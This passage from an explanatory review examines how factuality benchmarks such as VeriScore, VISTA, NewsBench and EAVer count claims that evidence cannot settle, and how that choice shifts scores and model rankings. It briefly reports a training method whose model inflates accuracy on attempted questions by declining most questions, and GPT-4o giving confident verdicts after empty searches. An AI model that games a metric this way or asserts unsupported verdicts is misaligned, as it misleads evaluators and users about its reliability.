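### A third verdict, counted as half an error

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues label unsettled claims separately. Their program rewrites its search queries over five rounds, then labels each claim "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable". It is supposed to use the first two labels only when it has found strong evidence.

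The researchers combine the labels into a hallucination score:

hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) ÷ √(verifiable claims)

An undecidable claim lowers the score half as much as an unsupported one because it may be accurate but out of date, lack context, or be missing from the web. The researchers chose this weight after examining examples by hand.

Suppose an answer has 16 verifiable claims, of which two are unsupported and four are undecidable. Each undecidable claim counts half as much as an unsupported one, so the hallucination score is (2 + 2) ÷ √16 = 1. The score would be 0.5 if undecidable claims added nothing and 1.5 if they added as much as unsupported ones. Because the divisor is the square root of the number of verifiable claims, the score also rises with length. An answer four times as long with the same proportions would score 2.

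This choice affected which requests went into the test as well as the scores. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used the formula to select 1,000 real user requests that had given language models the most difficulty. A different weight for undecidable claims would probably have selected somewhat different requests.

The third label also helped the researchers explain a surprising result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, had the same or a lower share of supported claims than the 70-billion version under every scoring method they used. They attribute this to the larger model's more subjective writing, which produced more undecidable content. With only a "not supported" label, a reader might have concluded that the larger model made more factual mistakes.

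### Four reasons why a claim has no support

*VISTA* goes further in separating the reasons, for chatbots that answer from a document. It first decides whether the document or earlier conversation supports a claim. If neither does, it chooses one of four labels:

- **Contradicted:** the document says otherwise. For example, the chatbot calls a park an indoor laboratory, and the document describes it as outdoors.
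- **Lacking evidence:** the claim is factual, but the document doesn't address it.
- **Out of scope:** the claim is an opinion or personal experience, such as someone's favorite painter.
- **Abstention:** the chatbot says it doesn't know.

The researchers had three linguistics students apply these labels to 888 claims from existing collections of conversations. The students found support for 418, or 47%. Of the rest, 227 were out of scope, 213 lacked evidence and 22 were abstentions. Only 8 were contradicted, even though the researchers had deliberately included 20 conversations in which a language model had predicted a contradiction.

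They also compared the students' labels with the original labels for the same 227 chatbot turns. The two disagreed on 60 turns (26.4%). In 52 of these, the original annotators had accepted the turn, but the students found something unverifiable in it. The reason was an unsupported or contradicted claim in 34 turns and subjective or uncertain content in the other 18. The researchers acknowledge that different instructions may explain some of the change, so the new labels aren't necessarily better in every case. But the comparison shows that "unverifiable" had meant different things to different annotators.

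Language models can apply these finer labels moderately well. GPT-5 chose the students' label for 82% of claims, and the weakest of eight models did so for 65%. Always choosing the most common label would have matched theirs 47% of the time.

But the main comparison in *VISTA* doesn't use the finer labels. The older datasets only label turns as verifiable or unverifiable, so *VISTA* merges its four reasons into one "unverifiable" label to make the results comparable.

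### When an unsettled claim counts as true

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule to VeriScore. Specialists with fact-checking experience developed its standard for judging claims in AI answers about politics. After searching, raters may mark a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicts it. They mark all other claims "true", including ambiguous ones and those on which experts could legitimately disagree.

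Passing disputed statements makes sense in politics, where a fact-checker who calls one false may seem to be taking sides. But this rule also passes made-up claims that nothing online mentions, so a low rate of false claims doesn't show that the remaining claims are true.

The rule also did not produce much agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 on the test claims, and the researchers found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Raters could agree on which governments had said so and still disagree about whether that was enough to support the claim.

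The AI judge that applies the standard to new answers tends to reject too many claims. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. They decided that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some important way. Wilde and colleagues call these rejections correct or defensible, but under their own rule an ambiguous claim should count as true, so some of the defensible rejections are still mistakes.

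Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a similar instruction in *AutoData*, which develops a way to choose training documents for language models. To find out how many factual errors each document contained, they asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to list only errors it was confident about from general knowledge. Their prompt included the instructions "When uncertain, do not list" and "False positives are worse than false negatives."

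Of these methods, this one is most like a person working under a no-look-up rule with no flag. In the decision rule for raters, the prompt increases the penalty for rejecting a true claim. If that penalty is three times the penalty for accepting a false one, the model should list a claim only when the probability that it is false exceeds 0.75, so it should leave out a claim that is 60% likely to be false.

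In a subset of 4.48 million documents, Gemini listed no errors in 72%. Some of these may be free of errors and others full of names and dates that Gemini couldn't judge, but both get an error count of zero. The ambiguity did little harm in this project because the two selection rules that Meng and colleagues adopted ignored the error counts and relied on features such as document length and varied wording.

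Two other schemes penalize unverifiable claims less than unsupported ones. *GroundedGEO* (2026) proposes lowering the rank of search candidates that make unsupported claims, but it records unverifiable claims as abstentions and doesn't penalize them. *Nomad* (2026) scores AI-written research reports. It gives a claim 0.25 points if none of its cited pages can be opened, and 0 if the pages open but don't support it. The paper justifies the partial credit by saying that a missing source is not a contradiction. But a page that doesn't mention the claim doesn't contradict it either, and a claim that cites only such pages gets 0.

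### Same verdicts, different scores

The next table shows how much these conventions matter by comparing four rules on the same verdicts, which Song and colleagues' annotators gave for 320 claims.

| How inconclusive claims count | Where a similar rule appears | Share counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| As errors | FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore | 55.0% |
| As half an error | FactBench | 76.1% |
| Not at all | – | 95.1% |
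| As true | NewsBench | 97.2% |

The labels from *VISTA* show a similar spread. Excluding opinions and abstentions leaves 639 claims. The score is 65% if claims that lack evidence count as errors and 99% if they count as true. In both sets, this choice affects the score far more than the contradicted claims do.

Changing how false claims are counted can also reverse a ranking of models. Wilde and colleagues tested four models from spring 2026, which their developers have since replaced, and counted false claims in two ways.

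| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% |

Grok ranks last by the first count, and Claude ranks last by the second. Grok's answers contained more claims (an average of 19, compared with 17), so each answer had more chances to include a false one.

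Empty replies caused a bigger reversal in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. One training method, FAITH, taught a model to reply in a word or two, so most of its replies to general factual requests contained no claims. The researchers scored these replies 0, and FAITH finished last with an average of 10.1%. When they excluded the empty replies, its average rose to 78.1%, well above the other methods' published scores of 58% to 62%. The two averages imply that only about 13% of FAITH's replies contained any claims.

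The same study retested KnowRL, a training method that rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Its developers measured accuracy only on the questions the model attempted. By that measure, training raised accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7% on a set of 500 difficult questions. But the trained model declined 93% of them, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, or from 1.8% to 0.4% of all 500 questions.

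Researchers who use more than one checking program also have to decide how to combine the verdicts. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search tool. One program rated 28.8% of them unsupported and another rated 11.0% unsupported. The combined rate is 8.7% if both programs must reject a claim for it to count as unsupported, and 31.1% if one rejection is enough. The researchers trusted neither program's rate, but both programs flagged the most unsupported claims in answers about finance. Comparisons between subjects may therefore be more reliable than the overall rate.

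Changing the evidence has a similar effect when claims that the evidence doesn't mention count as errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies a second time, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search. The untrained model's score fell from 35% to 14%. Two training methods, including Chen and colleagues', had scored slightly below it with web search but scored slightly above it with Wikipedia. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the rest were probably missing from the articles rather than contradicted by them, but the two-way verdict doesn't record the difference.

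### What do AI companies report?

AI companies publish hallucination rates in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 states that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. A language model with web access graded them. The 0.8% figure is comparable to GPT-5.5's 0.85% in NewsBench only if both graders treat unsettled claims the same way. A grader that followed VeriScore's rule would report a much higher rate for the same text.

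In September, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a change in the reported rate comes from the model and how much from the way hallucinations are counted.

Anthropic has reported "unsure" answers separately from wrong ones, which lets readers calculate a model's accuracy both over all questions and over those it attempted. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time on ECLeKTic, a set of difficult questions in 12 languages. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, its accuracy was about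 33% over all questions and 73% over those it attempted. But "unsure" here records the model's own doubt about a question with a known answer. The results don't show how Anthropic counts claims in longer texts that a checker can't settle.

### How do these labels compare with a human flag?

Human raters flag a claim as unverified when they don't know whether it is true, while the labels "inconclusive", "undecidable" and "lacking evidence" mean that the available evidence doesn't settle it. Either can happen without the other. In one example from *VISTA*, the claim that the Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio is labeled "lacking evidence". The label was correct because the reference document didn't mention other teams, but a baseball fan working from memory would mark the claim as a known error, because the Cincinnati Reds also play in Ohio. An automatic score that relies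 on a fixed document can therefore fail to settle a claim that an ordinary reader could.

*EAVer* (2026) describes a program that judges a claim directly when it is confident and searches for evidence when it is not. This is close to flagging, since Scarecrow's raters also had to decide which claims to look up, but the program then does the look-up itself. The method works only if the program's confidence is well calibrated, because it never searches for evidence on a false claim that it confidently accepts.

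The final verdict is still either "supported" or "unsupported". To measure the most harmful mistakes, *EAVer* reports the false support rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that the program accepts. A program could score a perfect zero by rejecting every claim, so the paper also measures how well the program identifies both supported and unsupported claims. Neither figure shows how many unsupported claims were false and how many were unsettled. To show that, researchers would have to publish separate counts of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims, as Song and colleagues did for their 320 claims. Readers could then apply whichever counting rule suited their purpose.

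## How well does a second round of checking settle flagged claims?

A second check may settle a flagged claim correctly, settle it wrongly, or leave it open. For example, a search for Dr. Michael Fanning could turn up his foundation's staff page, a page about another man with the same name, or nothing at all.

Nobody has published a second-round check of Scarecrow's flags, so the best evidence comes from studies in which people or programs looked up claims of all kinds. Flagged claims are probably harder to settle than claims in general, because the first reader has already judged the ones about well-known facts.

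### How many claims stay open after a search?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, from October 2026, gives the most useful figures on claims looked up by people. The study used eleven language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A program split the answers into 1,913 claims. For each claim, it searched the web and kept up to ten pages from an approved list of government, academic, corporate and news sites. Three professional annotators then read the pages independently and recorded any passage that settled the claim.

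| Label | Claims | Share of checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 53% |
| Refuted | 250 | 14% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 32% |
| Unevaluable (such as opinions) | 175 | – |

Nearly a third of the checkable claims remained unresolved, even though the search had found at least one approved page for all but two claims. The guidelines give the example of a claim that a man called Ohtani was born at 21:03 on a particular day. Few sources would give the minute, even if many gave the date. A wider search would probably have settled some of the 559 claims, because annotators couldn't follow links to other pages and the search excluded PDF files.

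If one of the three annotators chose "Supported" or "Refuted" and the other two chose "not enough information", the single verdict became the label because it came with evidence. They used a majority vote only if some annotators thought the evidence supported the claim and others thought it refuted it.

This rule makes sense if annotators often overlook the deciding passage. Suppose each of the three independently has a 60% chance of finding it. At least two will find it 65% of the time, but at least one will find it 94% of the time. The rule also lets more mistakes through. If each annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that a page settles an open claim, at least two will make this mistake less than 1% of the time, but at least one will make it 14% of the time. Recording the passage makes these mistakes easier to catch, because another person can quickly check whether it says what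 the annotator thought.

Two more people checked the labels on 50 claims, and all the labels agreed for 94% of them. They worked from the passage the original annotators had used, so the agreement is good evidence that people read the passages the same way. It doesn't show whether a better search would have settled the open claims.

If annotators found no page mentioning an event, a claim that the event had happened stayed unresolved, but they marked a claim that it had not happened as "Supported". The guidelines give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024.

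Each annotator spent about three minutes per claim, and the three together cost about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, looking up all 4,000 flagged claims in the earlier 10,000-claim example would cost $30,000, while looking up a random sample of 50 would cost $375. The labels may also go out of date, since the answers to 46% of the questions could change. A second-round checker should therefore record the date of each look-up, especially for claims about who holds a job.

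### Do people check better with help from a program?

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, measured how often people who search the web judge claims correctly. It used 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. Crowd workers with web access matched this label 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. A program based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also searched the web, matched it 87.7% of the time.

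The researchers counted the workers' "Unsupported" and "Disputed" labels as "Inaccurate", and "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so the results don't show how many sentences remained unsettled. The instructions were also unclear about claims for which a search finds nothing. Under them, a claim was accurate "if no reputable contradictory evidence exists", so a claim about an invented foundation would be accurate. But a worker could reasonably have chosen "Unsupported" for the same claim, which the researchers counted as inaccurate.

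The researchers then combined the program with the workers. They ran the program 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed. If this was 62% or less, they used the workers' majority verdict instead. The program flagged 280 sentences for the workers in this way, and the workers were right about 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the program. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

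In the next experiment, ten separate groups of workers judged sentences on which the program had low confidence. One group worked without help and the others saw different parts of the program's output. The table shows individual workers' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| Help from the program | All sentences | When the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
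| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better when the program was right and no worse when it was wrong. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdicts often accepted its wrong verdicts. Another group saw an argument for each verdict and was right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without help.

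With quotations and several workers per sentence, the majority verdict was right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This figure may be slightly higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences and let people from the earlier experiments take part again.

Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that the program did not pass on to the workers. The published figures imply that the program was confidently wrong about roughly 125 sentences, while the workers were wrong about 43 of the sentences they checked.

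The quotations also no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when workers had more experience. In that round, individual workers without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing workers the program's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. A bonus for accuracy, tested separately, did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

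Other recent studies also support showing evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw passages selected by a search program worked faster than those who had only the full document, with comparable quality. People who saw a language model's explanation were also quick, but they trusted it too much and were less accurate.

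In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They found the underlying documents more useful than any other information, whether or not the system was right. Workers who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. People who are more likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore be less likely to read the evidence against it.

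Experts also seem to judge better when they review a specific dispute. The experts in *DeepFact* were 60.8% accurate when they worked alone. They later reviewed claims where a program disagreed with the existing label. The program had to give its evidence, and the expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After four rounds with increasingly capable programs, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. Four in five of these claims were unsupported, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. Reviewing disputes also can't correct an error that the expert and the program share.

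### Can a program do the second round by itself?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* also tested six language models on its 1,738 checkable claims. Its main measure is macro-F1, averaged over the three labels. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four smaller Japanese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
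| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| A long extract from that page | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The last row is closest to a real second-round check, though it is still easier because one of the extracts always included the passage the annotators had used. The smaller models did nearly as well as the larger ones when given the right passage, but most fell further behind when they had to find it among several pages. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

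The paper doesn't give separate scores for the three labels, so these results don't show whether models had more trouble with open claims than with false ones. It does describe a bias toward "Supported" in the Japanese model LLM-jp-4. When the researchers added the original question and the whole answer to the quoted passage, the share of claims the model gave that label rose from 54% to 93%, though the correct share was 53%. The researchers had instructed the model to judge only the target claim, but it seems to have treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected. A project that uses a small model for second-round checks should therefore rewrite each flagged claim to make sense alone, and leave out the surrounding text.

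Fact-checking programs can fail to find the evidence or fail to use it properly. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that replacing the pages a program had retrieved with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. They concluded that finding evidence was the main problem.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested which errors remain when the evidence is easy to find. They gave a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family 293 claims, along with collections that contained little besides the annotators' own evidence. The model wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model's input included all the evidence.

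In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself did not reach a verdict. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but the system's safety rules changed it to "not enough information". For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model read a sentence that contradicted this and correctly concluded that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported that verdict, the rules replaced it, and the final label wrongly suggested that the evidence was missing.

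With full collections of Wikipedia and web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, so finding evidence mattered in this study too. More elaborate search procedures did not clearly recover the loss. Also, when the researchers sent the model exactly the same 293 requests again, 20 verdicts changed. If a program leaves a flagged claim open, a person should therefore look at the evidence it found before searching for more.

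### What happens when a search finds nothing?

Some claims can't be settled online, particularly claims about recent or local events. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, published in March 2025, tested this with 92 machine-written news stories that the researchers designed to contain errors. In one story, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who had died, rejoined the Lakers. Another reported a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts.

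OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 697 claims from stories it had written, first from memory and then with Google search results. Search cut the share of claims it left undecided from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. The effect was very different for true and false claims.

| Claims | Search | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 true | No | 87% | 2% | 11% |
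| 165 true | Yes | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| 532 false | No | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| 532 false | Yes | 70% | 13% | 16% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because they leave out a few correct verdicts with faulty reasoning.) Search made GPT-4o much better at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones. GPT-4o looked better overall with search because about three quarters of the claims were false.

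A set of flagged claims could easily have the opposite mix. Suppose 90 out of 100 are true. At these rates, GPT-4o with search would call about 20 claims false, though only seven of them would be, and would leave another 17 open. About a quarter of the claims it settled would appear to be false, when the real share was 10%. A researcher who estimated the share of false claims from these verdicts would make the original model look much less accurate than it was, unless people rechecked a random sample of the verdicts.

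The search returned nothing for 114 claims. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 were right. The researchers suggest that the empty results may have prompted it to guess that the claim was false. This guess would often be right in a collection of mostly false claims, but it would misjudge obscure true ones.

GPT-4o is several generations old, but later studies describe similar behavior. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models, including some with web search and reasoning, called about 90% of claims true or false to some degree and often gave a verdict when they lacked evidence. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was given a table with a missing value and told that missing meant unknown. The model noted that the value might change the result and could have looked it up with one request,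 but it gave a firm answer without doing so. No newer study in this group repeats the news experiment, so it is unknown how often current models guess after an empty search.

Developers give programs different instructions for such cases. *LLMpedia* (2026) prompts the model to call a claim "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it, and "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) prompts the model to call a claim refuted when credible sources are lacking. If a search for Dr. Fanning's foundation found nothing, a model following the first prompt would leave the claim open, and one following the second would count it as false.

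*ClaimCheck*'s prompt also reserves "Not Enough Evidence" for claims with no relevant evidence after a thorough search. That label would apply to Dr. Fanning too, so the model would have to choose between two conflicting instructions. *LLMpedia*'s rule is the better choice for keeping unverified claims separate from false ones. *ClaimCheck*'s rule may suit rumors about major public events, because reporters would probably have covered those events if they had happened.

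### When the reference labels are wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on labels that people assigned earlier, and some of those labels are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 statements from 14 collections that researchers use to test fact-checking programs. Each statement came with a document and a label marking whether the document supported it.

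Four language models judged every statement. If a model disagreed with the label and three automatic checks all approved its reasoning, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They reviewed 344 statements and found that:

- 159 were ambiguous, or 9.1% of the whole collection
- 117 had the wrong label, or 6.7%
- 68 had the right label, and the model was wrong

When a model disagreed with a label and gave a reason that seemed sound, the model was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. The published totals also imply that most of the corrected labels had marked statements as unsupported when the documents supported them.

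Many of the ambiguous cases depended on what the reader knew. In one, the statement and the document used different names for the football club Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United". A reader who knows both names would accept the statement, while another might not. Other statements were vague, lacked context or rounded a number.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements changed the ranking of the nine programs. MiniCheck, a small program built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. These programs are now old, but the same problem would affect a comparison of new ones. If 6.7% of labels were wrong, a perfect program would score only 93.3%.

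The true error rate in this collection may be higher, because the researchers did not review the other 1,405 statements by hand. They also warn against applying their figures to the 14 original collections. They had discarded about 45% of the statements they started with, mostly because a language model had classed them as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

Second-round checkers could use a similar procedure on flagged claims, where two programs judge each claim and a person reviews those on which the programs disagree. The reviews by Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per statement. Many cases still needed a second look because the two reviewers had at first agreed only 52.4% of the time.
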